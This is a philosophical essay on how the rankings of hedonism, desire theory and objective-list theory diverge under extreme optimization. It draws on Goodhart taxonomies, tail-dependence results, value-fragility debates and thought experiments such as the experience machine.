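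An optimizer could also look for the life with the highest total of pleasure and desire satisfaction. If the two correlate at 0.6, the best of a million lives would score about 4.35 standard deviations above the mean on each. Compared with the life that maximizes pleasure alone, it would have about half a standard deviation less pleasure and 1.4 more desire satisfaction. Gwern points out that the best all-round candidate rarely comes first on any single trait, so someone who insists on a winner in one category will usually miss it.

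These scores measure how unusual a life is among the million, and 2.9 is excellent by that standard. But a desire theorist who thinks that most of the achievable value lies between 2.9 and 4.86 would conclude that a life scoring 2.9 misses most of it.

### Extremes that occur together

Some correlated quantities do reach their extremes together. Share prices in different industries can move fairly independently in ordinary months and then all fall in a crash. Statisticians call this asymptotic dependence, which means that the probability of two quantities both being extreme stays comparable to the probability of one being extreme, however high the threshold.

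*Probabilities of concurrent extremes* (2015) addresses a similar question, whether extremes in two places came from the same event or from different ones. The probability that they came from the same event depends only on how the quantities are linked, so stretching or squeezing either scale doesn't change it as long as the order of the cases stays the same. This is useful for well-being because nobody knows whether the step from 8 to 9 on a happiness scale is as big as the step from 3 to 4. A figure like 2.9 standard deviations depends on the answer, but whether the same life ranks first on both measures does not.

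Theories of well-being might agree more about the worst lives than about the best. Constant severe pain takes away pleasure, frustrates most desires, and makes friendship and learning difficult, so the worst lives according to one theory are probably among the worst according to the others. Afghanistan ranks last for both life evaluation and positive emotions, which is consistent with this, although a single country is weak evidence.

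The same life would be best on every measure only if some common cause kept raising every good at once. Health does this to some extent in ordinary lives. But once everyone is healthy, the remaining differences would come from things like temperament and ambition, which affect the goods separately. If that is right, the three theories should agree more about which lives are worst than about which are best, whereas a bell-curve model predicts equal agreement at both ends.

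### Regressional Goodhart

The difference between the two winners is also an instance of the mildest kind of Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal $G$ directly, and so permits only the options that score above some threshold on a proxy $M$. They describe four ways in which the relationship between $M$ and $G$ can collapse:

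- Regressional: $M$ is an inexact measure of $G$, so choosing options with a high $M$ also selects for the error in $M$.
- Extremal: a high $M$ occurs only in conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes to raise $M$ and breaks its link with $G$. One example is a teacher who simply changes the marks on a test. Nobody learns anything.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, take advantage of the regulator's use of $M$. If a government paid mayors according to their towns' average happiness score, some mayors would coach residents to answer 10.

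Demski and Garrabrant add that these four kinds tend to appear in order as optimization increases, with the regressional first, then the causal, the extremal and the adversarial. Solving the first is therefore no reason to think the rest are solved.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart, $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and the noise follows a bell curve. An option with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and a lot of favourable noise, so its $G$ will predictably be smaller than its $M$. They call this effect unavoidable because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at extreme values.

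Regression to the mean is the same effect in repeated measurements. The two rounds of Margolis and colleagues' desire questionnaire correlated at 0.78, so a person who scored 3 standard deviations above average the first time should score about 2.3 above average the second time, even if nothing in her life has changed. Part of her first score was luck, such as a good mood that day.

Estimation error becomes a problem when somebody picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose three policies are equally good, and an analyst's estimate of each is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high. With ten policies the figure is 1.54, and with a million it is 4.86. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this predictable disappointment the optimizer's curse.

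Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls every estimate towards a typical value, pulling less reliable ones harder. This removes bias from the forecast but, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, does not necessarily improve the choice, because it adds no information about the options. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the same option still ranks first.

The correction can change the choice when some estimates are much less certain than others, as could easily happen with unfamiliar lives. Say a familiar kind of life has an estimated score of 3, and the correction keeps 80 percent of it, leaving 2.4. A strange new kind of life has an estimated score of 4, but the estimate is so uncertain that the correction keeps only half, leaving 2. The familiar life is then the better choice. But it is hard to know how much to keep. Demski and Garrabrant warn that Bayesian estimates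 are often too hard to compute, and that they are trustworthy only if the possibilities under consideration include the truth. For lives that nobody has lived, even a typical value is hard to estimate.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, reserves "Goodhart" for things going unexpectedly wrong. It describes the regressional kind as error that is inevitable with any imperfect correlation. This objection seems fair for well-being. When a hedonist picks the most pleasant life and a desire theorist rates it at 2.9, nothing has gone wrong, because they want different things.

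A desire theorist who could see only the pleasure scores should make the same choice as the hedonist. Lewis makes this point about charities. The charity that looks best is probably not the very best, but it remains the best bet because nobody knows which other one is. This advice can fail if the discrepancy between measure and goal is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, in such cases, increasing the measure can lead to a worse result on the goal.

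### Guzey's objection

The reassuring figures in the table also assume that pleasure and desire satisfaction are positively correlated among the available lives. Alexey Guzey challenges a similar assumption about pleasure and meaning in the blog post *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*. He first claims that the two trade off one for one. He quotes the head of a start-up who feels crushing stress but draws great energy from the work, and a Vietnam veteran who both loved and hated the war. Then he adds more examples to the chart, including people who find something deeply meaningful and enjoy life very much, and the trade-off disappears. He concludes that nobody can survey all the ways to live, so writers look at whichever points suit their story.

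Margolis and colleagues' questionnaire results are evidence against a general trade-off in ordinary lives, but vivid examples can make one seem to exist where there is none. People tell stories about lives that are remarkable for either joy or meaning, so someone with little joy must have a great deal of meaning to be the subject of one. Joy and meaning will therefore look opposed in these stories even if they go together in the population at large. Statisticians call this illusion Berkson's paradox.

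Guzey's objection is stronger outside ordinary lives. The correlation between two quantities can be quite different from one population to another. Margolis and colleagues' figures describe people living now, but an optimizer with powerful technology would be choosing among lives unlike any of theirs, and nobody has a sample of those lives. It isn't clear what a fair sample would be, since someone would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of life.

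Lewis's conclusion about separate winners holds as long as the correlation is below 1. But the sign of the correlation determines whether the hedonist's winner also scores well on other measures. If the correlation among the new lives were −0.6 instead of 0.6, the most pleasant of a million would on average score 2.9 standard deviations below the mean for desire satisfaction, and a desire theorist would do much better by picking a life at random.

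## Extremal Goodhart: when the correlation itself breaks

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal is different at high scores, whereas in regressional Goodhart it is the same everywhere. For example, the correlation could be 0.6 among the lives people lead now but −0.6 among the lives an optimizer could produce.

This is the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Say a doctor has records of patients who took up to two tablets of a painkiller, and relief rose with the dose. Her prediction for one and a half tablets will be a little off because patients vary, and more records will improve it. A million more such records won't improve her prediction for forty tablets, because none of those patients took enough to damage their liver. The earlier figures for the most pleasant of a million lives were interpolation, since all the lives came from the population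 that the correlation describes. An optimizer that designs new kinds of life is extrapolating, like the doctor predicting relief from forty tablets.

### Where the train lines part

Alexander gives up his grip-strength comparison for a related reason. On the train map in his Slate Star Codex essay, the lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then the Red Line runs to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. He calls the shared stretch Mediocristan and the rest Extremistan, terms from Nassim Taleb.

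With correlated strengths, the amount of disagreement in ordinary cases predicts the amount at the extremes, which is how a correlation of 0.71 gives an expected score of 3.5. The train map doesn't allow that prediction. Passengers between Balboa Park and West Oakland agree about where the train is going, but their agreement is no evidence of how far apart Richmond and Warm Springs are. We have to look at the track plan to find out. Likewise, to learn how far theories of well-being diverge at the extremes, we have to look at what causes pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods to occur together.

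The lines on Alexander's map stand for whole moral systems, though, and a religious believer may find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable for reasons unrelated to anyone's well-being. A desire theorist could consider the same euphoria a waste without being horrified by it. So the map shows how theories could end up opposed, but not that hedonism and desire theory do.

Alexander also finds this conflict in himself. His moral intuition is to follow every theory at once, so he would feel awful if any one of them were taken to its extreme. Objective-list theories commit their supporters to the same reaction. Someone who thinks that pleasure, knowledge and friendship are all good for people will see a serious loss in any outcome that pursues one and abandons the others.

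### How thick tails reverse a correlation

A correlation can also reverse without any change in the underlying relationship. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use Manheim and Garrabrant's model, in which the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$, but they also consider discrepancies that do not follow a bell curve. In the basic version, the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal is $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. An optimizer then keeps only the options in the top fraction $\alpha$ on $M$. How $G$ changes as $\alpha$ shrinks depends on the tails of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

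If two options both exceed a high threshold on $M$, the one with the lower $G$ needed a larger discrepancy in its favor. Whether a higher $M$ still indicates a better $G$ depends on how far each option is likely to exceed the threshold.

If the discrepancy between the measure and $G$ is normally distributed, an option that needed a lot of luck to clear a high bar on the measure probably only just cleared it. Options with a better $G$ therefore tend to clear the bar by more, so a higher measure is still a sign of a better $G$, though a weaker one as the bar rises. If the correlation is 0.9 overall, it is about 0.54 among the top 1 percent of options by measure and 0.36 among the top one in a million.

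Suppose the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is exponentially distributed, and options are selected for scoring above some bar on the measure. Options that needed a large discrepancy to clear the bar then clear it by the same expected margin as those that needed a small one. Once the bar is higher than any option could reach on its goal value alone, a higher score gives no further information about the goal.

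A power-law discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning its extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Options that need more luck to clear the bar then clear it by a larger margin on average. Suppose goals run from 0 to 1, the bar is at 2, and the probability density of the discrepancy falls off as $x^{-3.5}$. Among options that clear the bar, those with a goal of 0 do so by 1.33 on average, and those with a goal of 1 by only 0.67. The highest scorers above the bar therefore tend to be the worst options.

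The table shows the average goal among the options that remain, in standard deviations above the mean, when measure and goal correlate at 0.9. The figures are calculations from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's set-ups. In the last two columns the goal is spread evenly between fixed limits, so it cannot exceed 1.7. (The paper misstates the variance of such a goal as 1. The table uses the correct value, 1/12.)

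| Options kept | Normal discrepancy | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Top 1% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

In the power-law column, moderate selection improves the goal a great deal, but severe selection loses nearly all of that gain, leaving the goal about where random selection would.

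El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case: do not keep a fraction smaller than $\varepsilon$. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 49 percent by their figure, though the formula gives 48. At 0.99 it means at least the top 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Pleasure and desire fulfilment correlated at 0.71 in Margolis and colleagues' data, for which the formula gives 99 percent. A cautious hedonist could then discard only the worst 1 percent of lives.

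That seems far too strict. The rule rests on a result for measures that are already very close to the goal, and it ignores constant factors. In the power-law column above, selecting down to the top tenth still improves the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own results show that harm can begin much later when the goal also follows a power law but has a thinner tail than the discrepancy. In one example the rule would stop at the top 1 in 256, while the measure only becomes harmful at about one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among the selected options rises towards 1, so harder selection makes the measure more reliable. The relative thickness of the tails matters more than the overall correlation, which is the figure researchers usually have. The rule's general idea of choosing among the good options without insisting on the top scorer is still sound. Quantilizers,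 a proposed kind of optimizer, do this by picking at random from a top fraction.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Theories of well-being violate the convenient assumption that the discrepancy between measure and goal is independent of the goal. Suppose the measure is pleasure, which a hedonist optimizes, and the goal is desire satisfaction, as a desire theorist would score it. If both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is $r$, then the discrepancy, pleasure minus desire satisfaction, has a covariance of $r - 1$ with desire satisfaction. This is negative unless the two are perfectly correlated, so people whose desires are exceptionally well satisfied usually have somewhat less exceptional amounts of pleasure.

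Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They classify outcomes mainly by where the average goal goes as the bar on the measure rises:

- Benign: the correlation among the selected options fades to zero, but the goal still rises towards its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

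The 2024 paper uses these terms slightly differently. The power-law column above is a strong case by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definitions, because further selection does harm, but a weak case by the newer ones, because the goal only falls back to its average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence changes little when goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. With $a$ for the variance of the goal, $b$ for the variance of the discrepancy and $c$ for their covariance,

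$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

so the goal goes on rising with the bar $m$. For pleasure and desire satisfaction on equal scales, the fraction works out to exactly $r$, the same rule that gave the scores for the most pleasant of a million lives. If $r$ is negative, the same formula has the desire theorist's score falling without limit, and no heavy tail is needed.

Dependence matters much more when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is always positive and averages 1, and the discrepancy is more likely to take enormous values when the goal is small. Raising the required score therefore selects for small goals. With one natural choice of constants, options that score above 100 on the measure have an average goal of about 0.0001. In this model, the average goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a thinner tail, because the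 goal must be even smaller for the discrepancy to reach the same value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the average value of the goal falls without limit. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same spread at every level of the goal, and only its tail gets thicker as the goal gets worse. An analyst who checked ordinary cases for bias and unequal spread would find neither.

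### Letting one theory be the measure and another the goal

These cases correspond fairly well to the three sizes of divergence described at the start (near miss, indifference and conflict). Jointly normal scores with a positive correlation produce near misses, in which the lives the hedonist ranks highest keep getting better by the desire theorist's standard, but more slowly than by the hedonist's.

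Indifference could arise if pleasure had a source that was independent of everything else a person wanted and could produce extraordinary amounts. Imagine a harmless implant that gives a few recipients a thousand times the usual pleasure and leaves the rest of their lives as they were. Anyone searching for the most pleasure will find those recipients, and their other desires will be about as well satisfied as the average person's. (The desire for pleasure itself is an exception, since the implant presumably satisfies it.)

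The theories conflict only if the largest amounts of pleasure come in the lives that go worst by other standards. That would happen if the implant worked best in people who had lost contact with their friends, or if it took up all their waking hours. In models with limited resources, conflict arises instead because the goods compete for the same budget. The mathematics of tails does not settle whether any real source of pleasure behaves like this, but it does show that a desire theorist cannot rule it out by pointing to a strong correlation among ordinary lives.

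The result also need not be symmetrical. If a desire theorist optimizes instead, the discrepancy changes sign and becomes satisfied desire that brings no pleasure. That discrepancy could have a thin tail even if pleasure without satisfied desire has a thick one. The hedonist's best life might then be dreadful by the desire theorist's standard, while the desire theorist's best life would fall only slightly short by the hedonist's.

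### Unknown tails and newly made lives

Nobody knows which of these cases applies, because respondents rate their feelings on scales from 1 to 7 or 0 to 10, and a capped scale cannot show a heavy tail. The same ceiling effect distorted the results of the 2010 income study.

A better questionnaire might not settle how heavy the tail of pleasure is, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure pleasure. If a quantity follows a power law, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, so a researcher who counted each tenfold increase in some physical signal of pleasure as one more unit would turn a power-law tail into an exponential one. Until someone can say what it means for one pleasure to be twice as great as another, the question has no definite answer. The same is true of desire satisfaction.

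The models also select from a fixed distribution. A higher threshold discards more of an existing population but never adds new kinds of cases. This reasonably describes choosing among a million existing lives, but a process that could redesign moods and motives would change the distribution itself. The theorems don't apply to a distribution that nobody has specified, so their conclusions might be too pessimistic about such a process or not pessimistic enough.

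El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a small simulation in which the optimizer affects what people want. A program recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever she has already consumed. They drew 100,000 versions of the program at random and scored each twice, once with the true rate of drift and once with a rate that was too low. The two scores correlated at 0.8. The best version had a true score of 56,539, while the version that scored best with the low rate had a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive and not compelling, and the numbers depend on choices they made. But the example is close to what would worry a desire theorist, because a program that can change someone's tastes can change which outcomes count as satisfying her.

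### Is value fragile?

*Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, takes an especially pessimistic view of extreme optimization. Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it, and that losing even one component of human value can ruin it. People who never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever, and people who didn't care about contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that simulate good experiences. If concern for consciousness were lost, a future could look like flourishing but contain no conscious beings.

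In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this. Once a powerful optimizer searches a space so large that slightly wrong values no longer correlate with the right ones, the option that scores highest on the wrong values is no better, judged by the right ones, than an arbitrary option.

In the power-law column, the goal also ends up back at its average. How bad that is depends on the set of options being averaged. If the optimizer chooses among recognizably human lives, the average is an ordinary life, which is disappointing but not terrible. If it chooses among all possible arrangements of matter, almost none contain a life, so the average is worthless. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the optimizer choosing from this larger set.

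Carlsmith explores how far the argument applies between people by asking how much one person, on reflection, would value the universe that another would create with unlimited power. "On reflection" means roughly after thinking everything through and removing the contradictions in one's values. He notes that some of his friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines. If Yudkowsky is right, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value with that power, just by taking a hedonistic view of well-being seriously. Even hedonists might not be safe from one another, because they could settle on slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure and each want to fill the universe with their own.

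People might converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Whether values converge is also separate from whether they are fragile. Two people could end up with slightly different values and still be happy with each other's best futures, or their values could be so fragile that any remaining difference would ruin those futures for them.

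Carlsmith doubts that the argument is conclusive. He thinks its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down, and that plenty of people would create a future far better than one with nothing of value in it.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, is more sceptical. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that Yudkowsky's examples delete a whole component of value. A drawing of a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but it doesn't follow that faces are fragile, because most errors in drawing a face are much smaller. She says she cannot describe any slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would really be a disaster to value satisfaction a little more, relative to joy, than one should.

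This reply works well for two objective-list theorists who weigh friendship and knowledge a little differently, but much less well for a hedonist and an objective-list theorist. Hedonism gives friendship and knowledge no weight of their own, which is the kind of deletion that Grace concedes is serious. Any target with only one good has the same problem.

The effect of a slight difference between theories also depends on which lives they differ slightly about. Suppose two theorists score every life out of 100, and their scores differ by at most 5 points for any life that an optimizer could produce. Then, however hard the optimizer searches, the life one theorist rates highest will score at most 10 points below the other's favourite on the other's scale, because each favourite shifts by at most 5 points when the other theorist scores it. So fragility requires theories that nearly agree about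 ordinary lives but disagree widely about some of the lives within the optimizer's reach. Grace's argument assumes that the difference stays small everywhere, while the argument from extremal Goodhart assumes that it does not.

Grace supports her assumption with an example from machine learning. Programs trained on many photographs produce convincing faces, so a program trained on many examples of human values might come similarly close to capturing them. But a face generator is built to produce typical faces. A welfare optimizer is more like a search for the image that a recognition program rates most face-like, which can end in patterns that no person would call a face.

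In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace also argues that if an imperfect system gains influence gradually and people can still modify it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. An optimizer that pursues only pleasure for a year, while people can still change its target, will do far less damage by a desire theorist's standard than one whose target nobody can revise.

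## The best life according to each theory, and how the others rate it

Ruth, an invented example, is a forty-five-year-old chemistry teacher who is close to her sister, sleeps badly, and has been trying for ten years to write a good novel. In this example, an optimizer has unlimited power over her life and one of the three theories as its target. Curing her insomnia would serve all three targets, so the results would differ only once easy improvements like this run out.

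### Pleasure without contact with reality

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) gives the best-known picture of where hedonism leads. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Inside the tank, you think it is all real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

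Nozick thinks we would not plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years has no character, so he is neither brave nor kind nor witty. And the machine confines us to a reality that people have made. Nozick then imagines a transformation machine, which turns us into whoever we would like to be, and a result machine, which produces any result in the world that we would have produced. He thinks something would still be missing, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

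When Nozick returned to the example in 1989, he granted that life in the tank is obviously better than a life of torture, and asked whether it would be the very best life, or tie for best. A hedonist has to say yes, since two lives that feel exactly the same contain the same pleasure. An optimizer for pleasure would therefore be indifferent to whether Ruth's novel and sister are real. It would put her in the tank because her talent, her publisher and her sister's moods limit her pleasure outside it, while only her brain's capacity for pleasure limits it inside.

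An optimizer for pleasure probably wouldn't leave Ruth with the imaginary novel either. Users of Nozick's experience machine choose the experiences they want, but the optimizer would choose for her, and it would give her steady euphoria if that is more pleasant than the feeling of literary success.

Some hedonists reply that refusing the machine shows what people want, not what is good for them, and researchers have since run experiments on why people refuse. Nozick also gives an example without the machine. He says we would not wish our children a happy life in which they never learn that their friends sneer at their work and their spouses deceive them. A desire theorist can easily explain this, because people want the admiration and fidelity to be real. Nozick rejects that explanation. He thinks we desire contact with reality because it matters, and that it matters whether or not we desire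 it, as an objective-list theorist would argue.

### Satisfying desires or replacing them

An optimizer for desire satisfaction could begin with what Ruth already wants. She wants to write her novel herself, so handing her a finished one would not work, but the optimizer could give her time, sleep and an ear for dialogue. It could not satisfy all her desires, because she wants her late father to read the book, and she wants to live both near her sister and by the sea, which are two hundred miles apart.

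Changing her desires would be easier. In the simple desire theory that Heathwood (2005) sets out in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, only things wanted for their own sake count. Each satisfied desire adds its intensity $d$ to the person's well-being $W$, and each frustrated desire subtracts it:

$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied}} d_i - \sum_{\text{frustrated}} d_j$$

Suppose Ruth's frustrated wish to write a good novel has an intensity of 8, so it lowers her total by 8. Helping her write the novel would raise the total by 16, and removing the wish would raise it by 8. Replacing the wish with a desire of intensity 100 that a certain lamp stay lit, and leaving the lamp on, would raise it by 108.

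Heathwood accepts a mild version of this reasoning. He says someone who will never be able to afford fancy dinners or concert tickets is probably better off keeping a taste for mashed potatoes and elevator music.

A case in Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) is closer to the lamp. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have ample supplies. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, provided you inject within an hour. If we simply add up satisfied desires, the drug makes your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, and expects that you would refuse and would always regret the addiction if he injected you anyway.

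Whether the lamp benefits Ruth depends on which of her desires count, since she would be horrified by the plan beforehand and delighted with it afterwards. Parfit describes an everyday version of the problem, in which he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and will be glad of whichever he does. If his later gladness decided which was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit instead compares how strong his preference would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of *King Lear*, he should stay at home. This is sensible for an ordinary evening, but Ruth's optimizer controls how glad she will be, so the comparison always favors the lamp.

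A desire theorist therefore needs a rule for desires that change, and there are several candidates.

One option is to count only the desires Ruth has now. That protects her from the lamp but also stops her from growing. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) imagines someone who wants to play pushpin, a trivial game, for one more day and will want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently would not be good for him.

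Another option is to count each desire only while the person has it. This handles Heathwood's example of a man who has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party but switches to easy listening a week before, and so should get easy listening. But under this rule, the lamp also counts as a benefit. Heathwood considers someone who craves a gadget because of a late-night infomercial. If the craving vanishes when the parcel arrives, the buyer gains nothing from getting it. If he stays glad to have it, Heathwood says he is better off, however the desire arose. An optimizer would only have to make Ruth's desire last.

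Desires about the past cause a further difficulty. Heathwood's handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes a man who refuses to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and regrets it for years. Perhaps it would have been in his interest to force himself to jump. But if such desires count, an optimizer could wait until Ruth is eighty and give her an overwhelming wish that her life had gone exactly as it did.

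Parfit's own solution is to count only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. The addict's global desire is to be free of the drug, so the morning cravings don't count. Heathwood objects that some people, and all or most animals, have no global desires, and that it isn't obvious why these should always override conflicting local ones. An optimizer could also rewrite Ruth's global desires so that she wanted to spend her whole life beside the lamp. To rule that out, Parfit would have to give priority to the global desires she had before the change, but then she could never outgrow them.

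Perhaps the most promising rule ignores a past desire only if it was conditional on the person still having it later. The would-be skydiver wanted to jump only if he still felt like it on the day. People's wishes about their own burial don't have that condition, and neither does Ruth's objection to the lamp, because she doesn't want to become that person even if she would enjoy it. So her objection still counts after the change. But the optimizer can make her new desire arbitrarily strong, and the rule doesn't ensure that her objection outweighs it.

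### Achievement without enjoyment

An optimizer for objective goods could make Ruth a great novelist and a first-rate chemist. It would have to do this by improving her abilities, since a book written by Nozick's result machine would not be her achievement. But knowledge and achievement don't require her to like what she does. If misery made her novels better, the optimizer would keep her miserable, and she might write many masterpieces but lose any wish to write more. Friendship is harder to make joyless, because it seems to involve liking someone.

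According to Parfit, hedonists ask whether knowledge or rational activity would be good if it brought no enjoyment and the person had no desire at all for it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that its value must lie in being liked. Desire theorists reach a similar verdict because they hold that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, an idea Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the resonance requirement.

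Most objective-list theorists can agree that joyless Ruth lacks something, because pleasure is on their list too. But if the goods simply add up, enough achievement makes up for any amount of lost pleasure, and an unlimited optimizer can always supply enough. A list theorist who wants to avoid this conclusion has to deny that the goods simply add up.

### Each best life judged by the other theories

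In the table, the hedonist counts pleasant feelings, the desire theorist counts the desires Ruth has now, and the objective-list theorist's list contains knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure.

| Ruth's life | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euphoria in the tank | Best, because no other life feels as good | Bad, because she wanted a real novel and her real sister | Bad, because pleasure is the only good left |
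| Her present desires satisfied | Good but well short of the best, because some things she wants bring little pleasure | Best, because she gets as much as possible of what she wants | Good, because she happens to want a novel and a close family |
| Desires replaced by the lamp | Excellent if the lamp delights her, worthless if she feels nothing | Terrible, because she loses everything she now cares about | Terrible, because a lit lamp gives her no knowledge, friends or achievement |
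| Joyless achievement | Bad, because she feels no pleasure and a good deal of tedium | Mostly bad, because she gets her novel but wanted to enjoy writing it | Best if the extra achievement outweighs the lost pleasure |

A desire theorist who counts each desire while Ruth has it would move the lamp from terrible to best.

Most of these disagreements are large. The desire theorist and the list theorist both rate Ruth's present life, with its insomnia and half-written novel, above the tank. The theories come closest to agreeing about the life in which the optimizer leaves her desires alone, but that depends on what she wants. If she wanted only to count blades of grass, the list theorist would see little value in her success. Parfit also imagines someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like to cause as much pain as he can without being caught. A theory that counts all his informed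 desires about his own life implies that this would be the best life for him.

The table also assumes that each optimizer sacrifices whatever its target leaves out. If pleasure, real friendship and achievement could be combined without reducing any of them, an optimizer might produce all three even if it targeted only one.

### Divergence inside each theory

Choosing hedonism would not settle what to do with Ruth, because hedonists disagree about which kind of pleasure matters. Some mean sensory pleasure, such as the warmth of a bath. Others mean attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased that something is so, for example that the shop is open. Stoicus, who wanted only peace and quiet, had no sensory pleasure but plenty of attitudinal pleasure. An optimizer for sensory pleasure would have drugged him, while an optimizer for attitudinal pleasure could have left him alone or made him ecstatic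 about the quiet.

Parfit discusses a real case of the same sort. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. The euphoria would have been more pleasant in the ordinary sense. But on the view Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism, the state of mind a person prefers is better for him, so Freud was better off in pain.

Hedonists who agree on what pleasure is can still disagree about how to spread it over a lifetime. Nozick points out that most people would choose a life of increasing happiness over one of decreasing happiness with the same total, and would give up some happiness to get it. An optimizer for total pleasure would rate the two lives equally.

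Desire theorists who add up satisfied desires diverge from those who count only global desires, and the gap grows with the length of life. Parfit compares fifty years of great happiness, love and achievement with an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living. If a year of the short life is worth 100 and a year of the long one 0.1, the long life has the higher total after 50,000 years. An optimizer that maximizes the sum would choose the long life if it could make it last long enough, but Parfit would globally prefer the fifty years.

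Objective lists differ in what they contain. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, and argues for leaving out the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life. Parfit includes both among his examples of items that might be on a list. An optimizer using Hooker's list could make Ruth more successful but somewhat unscrupulous, and she might no longer appreciate the beauty of music. It would count neither her worse character nor her lost appreciation of music as a loss to her. Perfectionists instead list the capacities that define the sort of creature one is. On their view, the best life for a cat is doing well what cats do. It is less clear what they would say about Ruth if an optimizer changed what sort of creature she was.

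### Heathwood's case that two of the theories are one

Heathwood's 2006 paper argues that the best versions of hedonism and desire theory are the same theory, by improving each until they no longer differ. If so, the same life would be best according to both, even under extreme optimization.

Heathwood starts with desire theory and an example from Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, but never hears of him again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit's desire is satisfied, but it seems absurd to say that Parfit is better off. Heathwood therefore counts a desire only when the person believes it is satisfied, whether or not the belief is true. On this version, which he calls Subjective Desire Satisfactionism, people are well off to the extent that they think they are getting what they want for its own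 sake.

He then turns to hedonism, arguing that well-being can't consist only of sensory pleasure because people like Stoicus are well off without it. He therefore adopts a version of hedonism based on attitudinal pleasure.

Finally, he explains attitudinal pleasure in terms of desire. To be pleased that something is so, for its own sake, is to want it for its own sake while believing that it is so. He argues that desire cannot instead be explained in terms of pleasure, because being pleased that you won already involves believing that you won, so pleasure is not a basic attitude. Both theories add up the intensities of the same states, so they give every possible life the same score.

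Heathwood tests the last step against three apparent counterexamples. He craved Froot Loops, a childhood cereal, and hated the first spoonful. He says he stopped wanting it as soon as he tasted it, so he never wanted it and believed he was getting it at the same time. When his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, he enjoyed it without having wanted it beforehand, but he wanted it as soon as it began. And he flosses without pleasure because he wants to floss only for the sake of healthy teeth.

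Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise a harder case. They think there could be people whose moral desires move them to act out of duty without any pleasure. Such a person might want to keep a promise for its own sake, know that she is keeping it, and feel nothing. Heathwood could answer with his later distinction between being merely disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction counts, she doesn't want to keep the promise in the relevant sense, and the two theories still match.

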